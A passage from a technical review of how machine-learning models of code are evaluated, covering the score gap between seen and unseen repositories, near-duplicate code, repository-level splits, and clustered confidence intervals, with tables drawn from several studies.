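| NCS | 25.17 | 17.96 | 6.66 | 29.03 | 18.07 |

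All five models lost between 22% and 38% of their score on Funcom, which fits the 24% that LeClair and McMillan found. On CodeSearchNet they lost between 57% and 75%. The drop may be smaller on Funcom because it has more than four times as many training methods, so a model is more likely to find something similar in another repository. But size is probably not the only reason, because the models still scored very differently on the two datasets when the training size, kind of split and amount of duplication were matched.

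A model gains from training on other classes in the repository as well as on code next to the method it is describing. A function-level split lets it train on other methods of the same class. A split by class removes those methods from the training data, which lowered scores by 22% to 29%. Then removing the rest of the repository caused more than half of the total drop for every model.

### Scoring the same methods after different training

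Even with repeated splits, the seen and unseen test sets contain different methods. Nie and colleagues removed this difference by comparing their models on the same test methods. They collected about 77,000 commented methods from 160 Java projects and built three training sets of 50,879 methods each. The mixed-project set contained methods from all the projects, the cross-project set left out the test projects, and the time-segmented set contained only code from before 2019.

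A Transformer network scored 58.1 BLEU on 3,362 methods after mixed-project training and 14.1 after cross-project training, a drop of 44 points, or 76%. The test methods were identical, so the lower score cannot be due to harder code. The share of cases in which the network reproduced the programmer's comment word for word fell from 41.1% to 1.7%. Two other models lost about 75% of their BLEU scores.

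The choice of split affected most earlier research too. Of the 18 earlier papers on comment generation and method naming that Nie and colleagues found, 15 used mixed-project tests, four used cross-project tests (at least one used both), and none used time-segmented tests.

In a time-segmented test, the model may have seen older code from the test project. On one set of methods from 2020, the Transformer scored 65.6 after mixed-project training and 56.3 after time-segmented training. On another set from that year, it scored 56.1 after time-segmented training and 14.3 after cross-project training. Removing recent code from training therefore lowered the score by about 9 points, and removing the test project entirely lowered it by about 42. A time-based split alone would not have shown most of the gap between seen and unseen repositories.

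These gaps are exceptionally large, and near-duplicates are a major reason. The main results exclude test methods that exactly match a training example. In another test, Nie and colleagues also removed methods whose code and comment were more than 90% similar to a training example, which eliminated about 65% of the test methods. The Transformer then scored 26.8 after mixed-project training and 13.1 after cross-project training. The gap shrank from 44 points to about 14, while its score on unseen projects hardly changed.

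### Does the ranking of models change?

The drop differs between models, so scores on seen repositories may not show which model is best on unseen ones. Nie and colleagues found this with Code2Vec and Code2Seq, two networks that propose a name for a method. Code2Vec had the higher F1, 57.9% to 46.5%, after mixed-project training, where the training data includes other methods from the test projects. After cross-project training, which uses only other projects, Code2Seq led 33.0% to 16.7%.

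Code2Vec picks a whole name from those in its training data, while Code2Seq builds a name from parts and so can produce one it has never seen. Code2Vec can therefore score well on a mixed-project test by choosing familiar names, but it loses points on a cross-project test when the right name is missing from its training data. With near-duplicates removed, Code2Seq led after all three kinds of training, so the reversal depended on test methods that closely resembled training examples.

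*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* describes the order of its five models as basically unchanged between splits, and advises that one kind of split is enough when time or data is short. The order is indeed similar in its table, where Deepcom, for instance, came last in every column.

NCS's lead over other models shrank or disappeared on unseen repositories. With a function-level split of CodeSearchNet, NCS scored 25.17, well ahead of Rencos at 19.56 and Astattgru at 15.83. With a repository-level split, all three scored between 6.65 and 6.86, and Astattgru's score varied by about three points between runs, so this test gives no reason to prefer NCS for unseen repositories. On Funcom, NCS stayed first with a repository-level split, but its lead over the next model fell from 5.2 points to 2.5.

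The C# experiments show the same pattern. In variable naming, the usage model beat the short-context model by 6.8 points on seen projects and by only 0.7 on unseen ones. Tests on seen repositories can therefore exaggerate how much better a new model is, even when they rank the models correctly.

### Which tasks lose most?

The table compares results across tasks, in order of relative drop. A dash means the growth in errors has no simple interpretation for that score.

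| Task and measure | Seen | Unseen | Gap (points) | Relative drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a variable in C#, graph network, accuracy | 85.5 | 78.2 | 7.3 | 9% | 50% |
| Completing method and class names in Python, accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | 10% | 30% |
| Naming a variable in C#, graph network, accuracy | 53.6 | 44.0 | 9.6 | 18% | 21% |
| Writing a comment, 28,000 projects, BLEU | 23.0 | 17.4 | 5.6 | 24% | – |
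| Predicting a test result, accuracy | 93 | 66.7 | 26 | 28% | 376% |
| Naming a method, Code2Seq, F1 | 46.5 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 29% | – |
| Naming a method, Code2Vec, F1 | 57.9 | 16.7 | 41.2 | 71% | – |
| Writing a comment, 160 projects, BLEU | 58.1 | 14.1 | 44.0 | 76% | – |
| Writing a comment, 160 projects, exact match | 41.1 | 1.7 | 39.4 | 96% | 67% |

Scores generally drop more on tasks where a model must produce the repository's own words than on tasks where it chooses from given options. The graph network's accuracy at choosing a variable depends little on names, according to its designers' tests, but naming and summarisation require a model to find the wording that the programmers chose. The usage model did both kinds of task, and its relative drop was 18% when it chose variables and 45% when it named them.

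The size of the drop also depends on the metric. An exact match requires the same words in the same order, and a model that has never seen a team's comments will rarely reproduce one in full. BLEU gives partial credit for common phrases, which the model can still produce, so the Transformer lost 96% of its exact matches but 76% of its BLEU score.

The two results for comments show that the size of the drop depends heavily on the dataset. With a function-level split, LeClair and McMillan's network trained on an average of about 70 methods from each project and 1.94 million methods in total. The mixed-project models of Nie and colleagues trained on about 320 methods from each project, but only 51,000 in total. Their training data therefore included much more code from each test project and much less Java code from elsewhere. Both differences would tend to widen the gap, as would the near-duplicates.

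Predicting a test result is an exception to the pattern. SEER only has to choose between two answers, but it still made nearly five times as many errors on unseen projects. Having few options limits the drop only if the evidence a model uses to choose between them is also valid in other repositories. Classifiers that look for security flaws often rely on evidence that isn't.

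## How can the gap be measured fairly?

The unseen repositories in a test may be harder than the seen ones. In the C# experiment, for example, the three unseen projects might have had more confusing names or longer files than the 23 projects that supplied the training data. A model would then score lower on those three projects even if it had trained on them.

Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Its training photographs come from Europe and its test photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out. If the North American fields are denser, even a model trained on North American fields will score lower there.

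Researchers found a real case of unequal difficulty in New York police records. A model that predicted which pedestrians stopped by police were carrying a weapon had its lowest precision in the Bronx. The researchers then trained one model only on stops in the Bronx and another on the same number of stops from the whole city. In the Bronx, the Bronx-only model had a precision of 7.4% and the citywide model 7.5%. Local training data didn't help, so the low score there was not due to unfamiliarity.

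### Comparisons that control for difficulty

The unseen score always comes from a model that trains on one group of repositories and takes its test on another. Koh and colleagues describe several ways to obtain a seen score to compare with it. Three of them matter most here:

| Comparison | Training data for the seen score | Test data for the seen score | Same test files as the unseen score? |
|---|---|---|---|
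| Train-to-train | Training repositories | Other files from the training repositories | No |
| Mixed-to-test | Training repositories and part of the test repositories | The rest of the test repositories | Yes |
| Test-to-test | Part of the test repositories | The rest of the test repositories | Yes |

A train-to-train comparison takes the least compute, because one model provides both scores. It doesn't control for difficulty, since the seen and unseen test files are different.

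A test-to-test comparison keeps the test files fixed and trains a second model on other files from the same repositories. Harder test files would lower both scores, so they can't explain a difference between them. But the second model needs as much training data as the first, and all of it has to come from the test repositories. None of the ten datasets in WILDS had enough.

A mixed-to-test comparison needs much less. Suppose the test repository, `chess`, has many files. Researchers split them in half and train two models. The first trains only on other repositories. The second trains on the same collection, except that the first half of `chess` replaces some of the other files, so the training set stays the same size. The researchers then test both models on the second half of `chess`. Nie and colleagues made this kind of comparison between mixed-project and cross-project training.

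In the wheat example, a mixed-to-test comparison gave an accuracy of 63.3% with some North American photographs in training and 49.6% without them. The 13.7-point difference therefore can't be due to denser fields. It may even be too small, because the model trained with those photographs has to fit both continents at once, and one trained only on North American fields might do better on them.

For Py150, Koh and colleagues ran only the train-to-train comparison. They divided the repositories at random, except for those from CodeSearchNet, which supply no test files, so both test sets are random samples from the same pool. Because the dataset has thousands of repositories, both test sets should contain a similar mix of hard and easy ones. The scores support this. The model correctly completed 68.0% of method and class names in the 261 unseen validation repositories and 67.9% in the 2,471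 unseen test repositories.

Researchers can also test whether two test sets are equally hard. *CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studied how well classifiers of programming-contest solutions handle code that differs from their training data, for example in author or date. As a control, the researchers assigned solutions to the two test sets at random. The two scores then differed by at most 1.03 points across all models and datasets. For repositories, the equivalent control would be to train a model on some files from both groups of repositories and test it on other files from each. Any large difference in scores would have to come from difficulty, because the model would have seen all the repositories.

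### Why the number of repositories matters

Random assignment balances difficulty only if there are many repositories. Many test files don't make up for having few repositories, because files from the same repository tend to be similar in difficulty.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it for medical trials as

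ρ = b / (b + w)

where b is the variance between clusters (here, repositories) and w is the variance within them. If ρ is 0, two cases from one repository are no more alike than two from different repositories. If ρ is 1, every case in a repository has the same result.

Suppose a test set has n cases, with m from each repository, and the score on a single case has variance σ². If the cases were independent, their average would have variance σ²/n. But each case is also correlated with the m − 1 others from its repository, which raises the variance to

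(σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, if 30,000 cases come from three repositories, with 10,000 from each, and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.05, or about 501. The 30,000 cases then provide as much information as about 60 independent ones. The table shows how these figures change when the same number of cases comes from more repositories. The last column gives the standard error for an accuracy of 78%.

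| Repositories | Cases from each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 501 | 60 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 51 | 589 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 100 | 6.0 | 5,042 | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 1.45 | 20,690 | 0.3 |

Adding cases from the same repositories soon stops helping. However large m becomes, each repository contributes at most 1/ρ effective cases, which is 20 if ρ is 0.05. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same limit for repeated questions to a language model. Ten judgments of the same item by a model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

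The value of 0.05 for ρ is an assumption. At 78% accuracy, it implies that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9 points across repositories. In medical trials, where the clusters are often clinics, ρ is usually lower. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* reports a median of 0.01 across 17 studies, and cites an earlier review with a median of 0.045 and a range from 0 to 0.28.

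Repositories can differ much more than clinics do. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long a coding agent's proposed changes take to be merged or closed, and estimated ρ at 0.39 across 392 repositories. This figure may not carry over to model accuracy, because it comes from waiting times. If it did, the 30,000 cases would be equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones, compared with about 300 if ρ were 0.01.

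### Test sets with three unseen repositories

The real C# test is about the same size as this example but less informative, because most of its blanks come from Lean. When repositories differ in size, the formula still works with Σmᵢ²/n in place of m, where mᵢ is the number of cases from repository i. For the sizes that Allamanis and colleagues list, this value is about 23,500 and the effective sample size is about 25, again assuming ρ = 0.05.

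The unseen accuracy of 78.2% would then have a standard error of about 8 points, which is more than the 7.3-point gap. Even with a ρ of 0.01, the standard error would be almost 4 points. Tests with thousands of repositories also found a gap, so this is no reason to doubt that one exists, but the C# result is weak evidence of how large it would be on other C# projects. Brockschmidt's repeated runs don't solve the problem, because they show how much scores vary with training, not with the choice of projects.

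Cvitkovic, Singh and Anandkumar (2019), in *Open Vocabulary Learning on Source Code with a Graph-Structured Cache*, also held out three unseen repositories (Javassist, Joda-Time and Mockito), chosen at random from 18 popular Java repositories that were themselves picked at random. Random choice prevents researchers from favouring easy or hard repositories, but three are too few for differences in difficulty to average out.

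The usual confidence interval is also too narrow with so few repositories. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts grouped by author and found that accurate intervals need corrections for both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. Three repositories give only two degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. In the example with 10,000 cases from each repository, the margin grows from about 10 points to 23.

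### Building a repository-level split

A careful repository-level split takes seven steps:

1. Group related repositories. A fork is a copy that someone develops separately, and a mirror is a copy that follows the original. Both belong in the same group as the original, as do separate parts of one project. Two of the 18 repositories that Cvitkovic and colleagues chose, `slf4j-api` and `slf4j-log4j12`, belong to the same logging project. Both ended up on the training side, but a random draw could have separated them.
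2. Assign whole groups at random to training, validation or test.
3. Balance the sets for size and label rates. One way is to sort the groups into bands of similar size and similar share of positive labels, and then assign them at random within each band. Otherwise, label rates can differ between the sets as sharply as they did for SEER.
4. Keep some unseen repositories for validation, separate from those in the test set.
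5. Repeat the experiment over several splits.
6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling repositories, not files.
7. Report the number of repositories and the score for each one beside the pooled average.

Grouped cross-validation is a systematic way to carry out the fifth step. Researchers divide the groups into, say, five parts and train five models, each tested on a different part and trained on the rest. Each repository is then scored once, by a model that was not trained on it. In scikit-learn, `GroupKFold` does this, and `StratifiedGroupKFold` also keeps label rates similar across the parts where possible. With few repositories, researchers can instead use `LeaveOneGroupOut` to leave out one group at a time. This requires a training run for every group, so it is impractical for thousands of repositories or very large models. In both methods, the models share much of their training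 data, so their scores are not fully independent.

### Confidence intervals from repositories

A bootstrap estimates how much a score might change with a different sample. Researchers randomly draw as many repositories as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score using all the cases from each repository drawn. They repeat this many times, for example 10,000, and the middle 95% of the scores form the 95% confidence interval. To get an interval for the gap between seen and unseen repositories, they have to draw from each group separately and subtract one score from the other each time.

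*Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) compares language models that search a repository for the files relevant to a reported issue. It uses two test sets, one with 499 issues from 12 repositories, taken from the popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the other with 500 issues from 153 repositories. A model succeeds if at least one relevant file is among its first three suggestions.

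Qwen3-30B succeeded 8.2 points less often than the best model on the first set and 8.4 points less often on the second. When the bootstrap resampled issues, the intervals were 4.6 to 11.8 points and 4.6 to 12.0 points, so the two results looked equally reliable. When it resampled repositories, only the interval for the set of 12 repositories included zero; the interval for the set of 153 did not.

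A formula can replace the bootstrap for a simple average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which for large samples are approximately

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Here s_ic is the score on case i in repository c, and s̄ is the average score. Suppose a model gets 90, 80, 70 and 60 cases right in four repositories of 100 cases each. The average is 75%, so the repositories differ from it by 15, 5, −5 and −15 cases. The squares of these differences add up to 500, and dividing the square root of 500 by the 400 cases gives a clustered standard error of 5.6 points. Treating the 400 cases as independent would give 2.2 points. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the usual one.

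When two models are tested on the same cases, Miller advises calculating the difference on each case and then the standard error of those differences. This suits a mixed-to-test comparison because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The number of repositories still matters, since training on part of a repository may help more in some repositories than others.

No method can get a reliable interval from very few repositories. A bootstrap over three repositories can draw only ten different combinations. Counting how many scores rise or fall doesn't help much either, because if training on part of a repository made no difference, all three scores would still move in the same direction one time in four. With six repositories, the chance is one in 32.

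*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) applies both methods to coding agents that use the same model in different set-ups. On 11 repositories from SWE-bench Verified, one set-up resolved 17.2 percentage points more tasks than the other, with an interval from 9.6 to 20.1 when the repositories were resampled. But that set-up did better in only six repositories and equally well in the other five, which gave an adjusted p-value of 0.06. On SWE-bench Pro, the improvement was only 13.0 points but appeared in all 11 repositories, and the p-value was 0.006. The SWE-bench Pro result is therefore better evidence that the set-up would also help in other repositories.

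### Pooled averages and large repositories

A pooled average gives every case the same weight, so a large repository can determine the result. For example, the graph network's 78.2% on unseen C# projects could come from 80% on Lean and 65% on each of the other two projects, in which case the average of the three project scores would be 70%. It could also come from 76% on Lean and 95% on each of the others, and that average would be 89%.

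Reporting each repository's score avoids this ambiguity. Researchers can also recalculate the average with one repository left out at a time, which needs no new training. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on bugs in distributed systems, reports results for each system and with each system left out in turn, because bugs from the same system may be correlated.

Another option is to limit the influence of large repositories from the start. Russo kept at most the 200 most recent proposed changes from each repository when comparing agents with human programmers. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a test of whether models notice gaps in research plans, gives each source the same total weight within a class, however many cases it supplies. Equal weights estimate performance on a typical repository, while a pooled average estimates it on a typical case.

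### Other errors in repository-level splits

Tuning a model on seen repositories can inflate the gap. Cvitkovic and colleagues took their validation data from the training files, as is common, and used it to decide when to stop training. A model can keep improving on such data by learning more about the training repositories, even after it has stopped improving on new ones. Koh and colleagues instead chose their settings using unseen validation repositories. They note that this slightly understates the gap, because those settings are not the best for seen repositories.

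Shared libraries make the gap look too small. Many repositories contain vendored libraries, which are copies of other people's code kept alongside the repository's own. If a training repository and a test repository contain the same library, the model has already seen part of the "unseen" code, so its score on the test repository is too high. Grouping repositories that share a library could put most of a dataset into one group, so it is usually better to remove the library files before splitting and search for near-duplicates to catch copies in unexpected places.

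Differences in training set size can also bias the gap, as in the Devign comparison. Holding out a very large repository can cause the same problem in cross-validation, because that run has much less training data than the others. Researchers can correct for this by randomly removing files from the larger training sets until all are the same size.

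## How much of the gap is copied code?

Copied code accounts for almost none of the gap in some datasets and about two-thirds of it in others. If a test file has a near-duplicate in the training data, a model can score well on it by repeating what it memorised. Test files from seen repositories are more likely to have one, because programmers copy files within a repository as well as between repositories.

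### Copies on GitHub

*DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017; reprinted in Máj, *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, 2023) measures file copying across about 4.5 million GitHub repositories. The researchers left out forks, which GitHub already labels as copies. Of the remaining 428 million files, 85 million were distinct, so about four in five were exact repeats of another file.

| Language | Files (millions) | Exact repeats | Repositories with at least half their files in another repository |
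|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 73 | 40% | 14% |
| C++ | 62 | 73% | 25% |
| Python | 32 | 71% | 18% |
| JavaScript | 262 | 94% | 48% |

The last column ignores differences in comments and spacing.

Most of the heavily copied files come from well-known libraries. JavaScript's package manager, npm, downloads the libraries a program needs into a folder called `node_modules`, which programmers are supposed to leave out of the repository. Only 6% of the JavaScript repositories include this folder, but these folders hold almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Frameworks also generate similar starter files for everyone who uses them. Lopes and colleagues sampled 20 pairs of similar but not identical Python files and found that 17 came from the web framework Django.

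Choosing popular repositories reduces duplication but doesn't eliminate it. Among the 10,000 repositories with the most stars in each language, exact repeats still made up 9% of Java files, 28% of Python files and 44% of JavaScript files.

### Copies in recent training data

Recent collections of code contain just as much repetition. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prepared training data from an archive of public GitHub repositories, using only the latest version of each. They grouped similar files and removed about half of each group. This removed 39.7% of the files across 11 languages, from 20.2% for R to 45.5% for Python.

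Since the procedure never removes more than half of a group, at least 79% of the files must have belonged to a group. Some of these files may not be close copies of each other, because the method also groups two files that each resemble a third. Even so, many near-duplicates remain in the data, and a repository-level split would leave some of them on both sides. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) reports that deduplication removed about 40% of the permissively licensed files in The Stack, an older collection.

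Some newer datasets also include past versions of each file, which adds much more repetition. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured this in a random sample of 306 active repositories. In a typical repository, all the versions together contained 19 times as much text as the current code. Removing exact copies hardly helped, because each version differs slightly from the last. Removing near-duplicates with a standard tool reduced the total to about twice the size of the current code.

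Deduplicated training data can still include code from a test repository. The tool keeps at least one file from each group of duplicates, and that file may contain the test answer. Chopra found that a typical bug fix from the SWE-bench benchmark also appears in 18 later versions of the files it changed. Researchers therefore also have to compare the training data with the test set.

### Detecting near-duplicates

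*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured how much copies affect test scores. The paper distinguishes three kinds of duplicates. Those within the training set give the repeated code extra weight during learning, and those within the test set give it extra weight in the score. "Cross-set" duplicates, which have one copy in each set, let the model answer from memory.

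To find near-duplicates, Allamanis lists the identifiers and literals in each file and compares the lists using Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two files is the number of identifiers and literals they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The method counts two files as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8 when each item counts once and above 0.7 when repeated uses count separately. It skips files with fewer than 20 identifiers and literals.

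For example, suppose a programmer copies a file with 20 distinct names and changes two of them. The files share 18 names out of 22, a similarity of 0.82, so they can count as duplicates. If the programmer changes three names, the similarity is 17/23, or 0.74, and the method misses the copy. Allamanis checked 200 of the detected pairs by hand, and all were real duplicates, but this check could not measure how many copies the method missed.

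Allamanis applied the method to ten datasets that researchers had used to train code models:

| Dataset | Files or functions (thousands) | Repeats | Test items with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-Small | 79.8 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Py150 | 126.0 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Python docstrings v1 | 105.2 | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| C#-19 | 28.3 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Java-Large | 1,863.4 | 20.2% | 24.1% |
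| Python Autocomplete | 70.4 | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| JavaScript-150k | 112.0 | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | 1,853.7 | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Python docstrings v2 | 194.6 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Concode (Java) | 229.3 | 68.7% | 77.8% |

The "repeats" column counts every member of a group except one. The last column is an estimate for a random split with 60% of the items in training. Its values are higher because any member of a group can be in the test set while another is in training.

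All ten datasets contained near-duplicates, even though their creators had tried to remove exact copies. Small collections of hand-picked projects generally had fewer. Concode, which had the most, consists of single methods instead of whole files.

### How copies bias a score

Allamanis expresses the effect of repeats on an average score as

f̂ = (1 − d) · f̄ + d · β

Here f̂ is the reported score and f̄ is the score when each distinct file counts once. The duplication factor d is the share of files in the dataset that are repeats, and β is the average score on those repeats. If a dataset has |D| files, of which |X| are distinct, then d = (|D| − |X|) / |D|.

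Suppose 24% of the files are repeats, and a model scores 70% on those and 45% on the distinct files. Its reported score is then 0.76 × 45% + 0.24 × 70% = 51%, which overestimates its score on new code by six points.

The same weighted average works for cross-set duplicates, with d as the share of test files that have a near-duplicate in training, β as the score on those files, and f̄ as the score on the rest.

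To measure the effect, Allamanis split several datasets at random by file, trained models without removing duplicates, and scored each model with and without the cross-set duplicates in its test set. The comparison uses the same trained model both times, so differences in training cannot explain the results:

| Task and measure | Model | With copies | Without copies | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
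| Predicting any JavaScript token, accuracy | Small neural language model | 55.1 | 49.1 | 11% |
| Predicting JavaScript identifiers, accuracy | Small neural language model | 17.7 | 8.6 | 51% |
| Predicting JavaScript identifiers, accuracy | PHOG | 61.4 | 48.9 | 20% |
| Predicting JavaScript strings, accuracy | PHOG | 43.9 | 25.6 | 42% |
| Naming JavaScript variables, accuracy | JsNice | 55.0 | 34.4 | 37% |
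| Naming Java methods, F1 | Code2Vec | 51.0 | 44.7 | 12% |
| Describing Python functions, BLEU | Translation network | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11% |

PHOG and JsNice are statistical models that do not use neural networks, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks.

Copies help most with names and strings, which are hard to guess unless the model has seen them. If 24% of the JavaScript test files had a near-duplicate in training, the formula implies that the small language model correctly predicted about 46% of the identifiers in those files, compared with 8.6% in the other files. This assumes that copied files contain about as many identifiers as other files. The true share of copies was probably lower than 24%, because Allamanis had removed repeats within the test set. The model's accuracy on copied files would then be even higher.

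When Allamanis increased the size of the vectors that the small language model uses to represent tokens, the model's accuracy rose faster on the test set with copies than on the one without. A larger model can therefore appear better than a smaller one partly because it memorises more. Allamanis recommends also testing a simple method that looks up the most similar training examples. If this method does surprisingly well, the dataset probably contains many copies.

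Copies in the training data generally did not help models with new code. On the test set without copies, Code2Vec scored 46.0 after training on deduplicated data and 44.7 after training with duplicates. JsNice was an exception. Its score fell from 34.4% to 29.4% after deduplication, possibly because it had less training data. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing repeated passages from web pages containing code raised a language model's average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40.

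Whether copies belong in a test depends on how people will use the model. A programmer who wants a copy of a file will paste it instead of typing it with a completion tool, so copies make a completion test misleading. But people who use JsNice to recover a program's original variable names often submit code that includes common libraries. JsNice's developers told Allamanis that the tool should learn every version of those libraries, and a test of this use should include the copied library code.

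### What a repository-level split removes

A repository-level split keeps copies of a test file from the same repository out of the training set, but copies from other repositories can remain. With a file-level split of Java-Large, 24.1% of test files have a near-duplicate in the training set. With the dataset's own project-level split, 8.9% do.

The project-level split therefore removes about 63% of the copies. In the file-level test, copies raised Code2Vec's F1 from 44.71 to 50.98, or about 6.3 points. If each copy contributes equally, removing those 63% would lower the score by about 4 points, and the remaining copies would still inflate the score on "unseen" projects by about 2 points. Copies can therefore inflate both the gap and the unseen score.

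To measure the gap without copied code, researchers can go through both test sets, seen and unseen, and remove every file that has a near-duplicate in the training data. They can then rescore the model without retraining it. In Nie and colleagues' tests on comments for Java methods, this kind of filtering removed about two-thirds of the gap.

### The gap that remains without copies

The C# variable misuse data provide the clearest evidence that copying is not the only cause of the gap. Allamanis found that only 0.5% of its cases were duplicates, yet the graph network's accuracy was about seven points lower on unseen projects.

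The share is so low because Allamanis and colleagues had already removed near-duplicates shared between projects. About 10.6% of the files were still repeats, but most of these were partly generated files, such as lists of version information, and contained few variables to choose from.

These copies account for less than 0.1 points of the gap. Even if the network chose correctly in every duplicated case, its accuracy on the other 99.5% of cases would be 85.4%, compared with 85.5% overall.

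A similar calculation for Py150 gives a weaker limit. Even if the model got every test case from a copied file right, those cases would have to make up at least 23% of the seen test cases to explain the entire 7.5-point gap that Koh and colleagues found. But the group sizes that Allamanis reports imply that only about 11% of Py150's files have a near-duplicate anywhere in the dataset. If the seen test files are typical of the dataset, copies explain at most 3 of the 7.5 points.

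### Copies shorter than a file

These calculations count only near-duplicates of whole files, so they miss methods copied into otherwise different files. For example, suppose two files each contain 100 distinct names, and the only names they share are the 30 in a copied method. Their Jaccard similarity is 30/170, or 0.18, far below the threshold of 0.8. But if one file is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the training data contains the answer to every blank in that method. Allamanis expects the effects of duplication to be larger when shorter copies count too.

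Studies differ on how common such copies are. Lopes and colleagues cite one in which 29% of C# files and 46% of Java files had a block of code that exactly matched another. In another study they cite, 11 of 20 Java projects shared no blocks of at least 15 statements with 22 popular frameworks. Chopra removed near-duplicate files and then looked for copies within repositories. In a typical repository, 4.5% of the source code was still in passages of at least 128 characters that also appeared in another of its files.

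For the C# variable task, short copies could explain the whole gap only if they covered about a third of the blanks in seen projects and the network got all of those right. Exact copies are probably too rare for that. The 29% figure is the share of files that contain any matching block, which may be only a small part of the file. Short copies with a few changed names could be more common, but nobody has counted them in this dataset.

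Copying is harder to tell from ordinary repetition when the passages are shorter. Chopra cites earlier research that found that code is largely redundant in stretches of one to seven lines. If two files in `ledger` begin with the same three-line check for a missing invoice, one programmer may have copied the other's code, or both may have followed the team's usual practice. The text is the same either way, so a search for copies cannot separate memorised passages from learned conventions.

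## Do the models remember names or learn structure?

Models do both, and the balance depends on the task. Models that choose among the variables in a program rely mainly on the program's structure, such as where each variable last received a value. Models that write a name or a comment depend much more on the names in the surrounding code. But a model can rely on names without remembering a repository, because a model trained on almost any code can learn that a variable called `count` probably holds a number.

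### Two ways to take names away

In an ablation, researchers remove one kind of input, such as names, and retrain the model. In a renaming test, they keep the trained model and change only the names in the test code. For example, they might replace `add_tax` with `func0` wherever it appears. The program still does the same thing, so a model that relied only on structure would give the same answer.

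The two methods can give quite different results. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeT5, a pre-trained code model, to summarise functions in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with the programmer's description. The model scored 22.6 on the original code and 16.8 when placeholders replaced the names in the test code. When the fine-tuning code had placeholders too, it scored 19.2. Renaming lowered the score by 5.9 points when only the test code was changed, but by 3.4 when the fine-tuning code was changed as well. The 2.5-point difference is probably due to the placeholders being unfamiliar in the first case.

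A model retrained without names for an ablation may have learned to use something else in their place, so a small drop in its score doesn't prove that the original model made no use of names. Because names help any reader understand what the code is for, renaming could lower a model's score a lot even if the model hadn't remembered names from a particular repository.

To find out how much of the seen-repository gap comes from names, researchers would need four scores from the same experiment. If s and u are the seen and unseen scores with names, and s₀ and u₀ are the scores without them, the contribution of names is

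(s − u) − (s₀ − u₀)

If the gap is 7 points with names and 2 points without them, names account for 5 points.

### The C# graph network without names

Allamanis and colleagues measured s, u and s₀ for their graph network, but not u₀. Each node in the network's graph has a label, which is the name of its token or grammatical unit. The researchers removed or changed the labels and edges in turn. The accuracies on seen projects, in percent, were:

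| Version of the network | Variable misuse | Variable naming |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.5 | 53.6 |
| No labels | 84.3 | 31.8 |
| Labels use whole names instead of their parts | 85.6 | 34.5 |
| Only edges for grammar and token order | 55.3 | 34.3 |
| Only the other edges, such as those for data flow | 78.4 | 52.9 |

Removing the labels lowered the score on variable misuse by 1.2 points, while removing the data-flow edges and similar edges lowered it by 30. The network can therefore choose variables almost as well without names, as long as it has information about how values move through the program.

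For naming, removing the labels lowered the score by almost 22 points. Labels that kept each name whole were nearly as bad as no labels. A network that treats `inputStream` and `inputBuffer` as unrelated words cannot use the `input` they share.

These ablations cover only seen projects, so they don't show what causes the gap. The complete network scored 78.2% on variable misuse in unseen projects. If the network without labels had scored about 84% on those projects, unfamiliar names would explain nearly all of the gap. If it had scored about 77%, the cause would have to be something else, such as unfamiliar types or harder code.

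Types are a plausible cause, because the network receives each variable's type separately from its name, and the ablation probably left the types in place. Allamanis and colleagues regard unknown types and unfamiliar vocabulary as main obstacles in new projects. They tried to reduce the problem with types by representing each one through the more general types it belongs to. For example, `List<int>` and `List<string>` both belong to `IList`, so what the network learns about one partly applies to the other. This doesn't help with a private class like `Invoice` in `ledger` if all its more general types are private too.

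### The graph-structured cache

Cvitkovic and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar vocabulary more directly. They gave graph networks different ways of handling new words and tested each network on 15 seen and three unseen Java repositories.

They started with a network that, like the model from Allamanis and colleagues, used a closed vocabulary (a fixed word list). Such a network treats every word outside the list as "unknown", so it cannot tell two of them apart. In the test data, 28% of variable names contained at least one such word.

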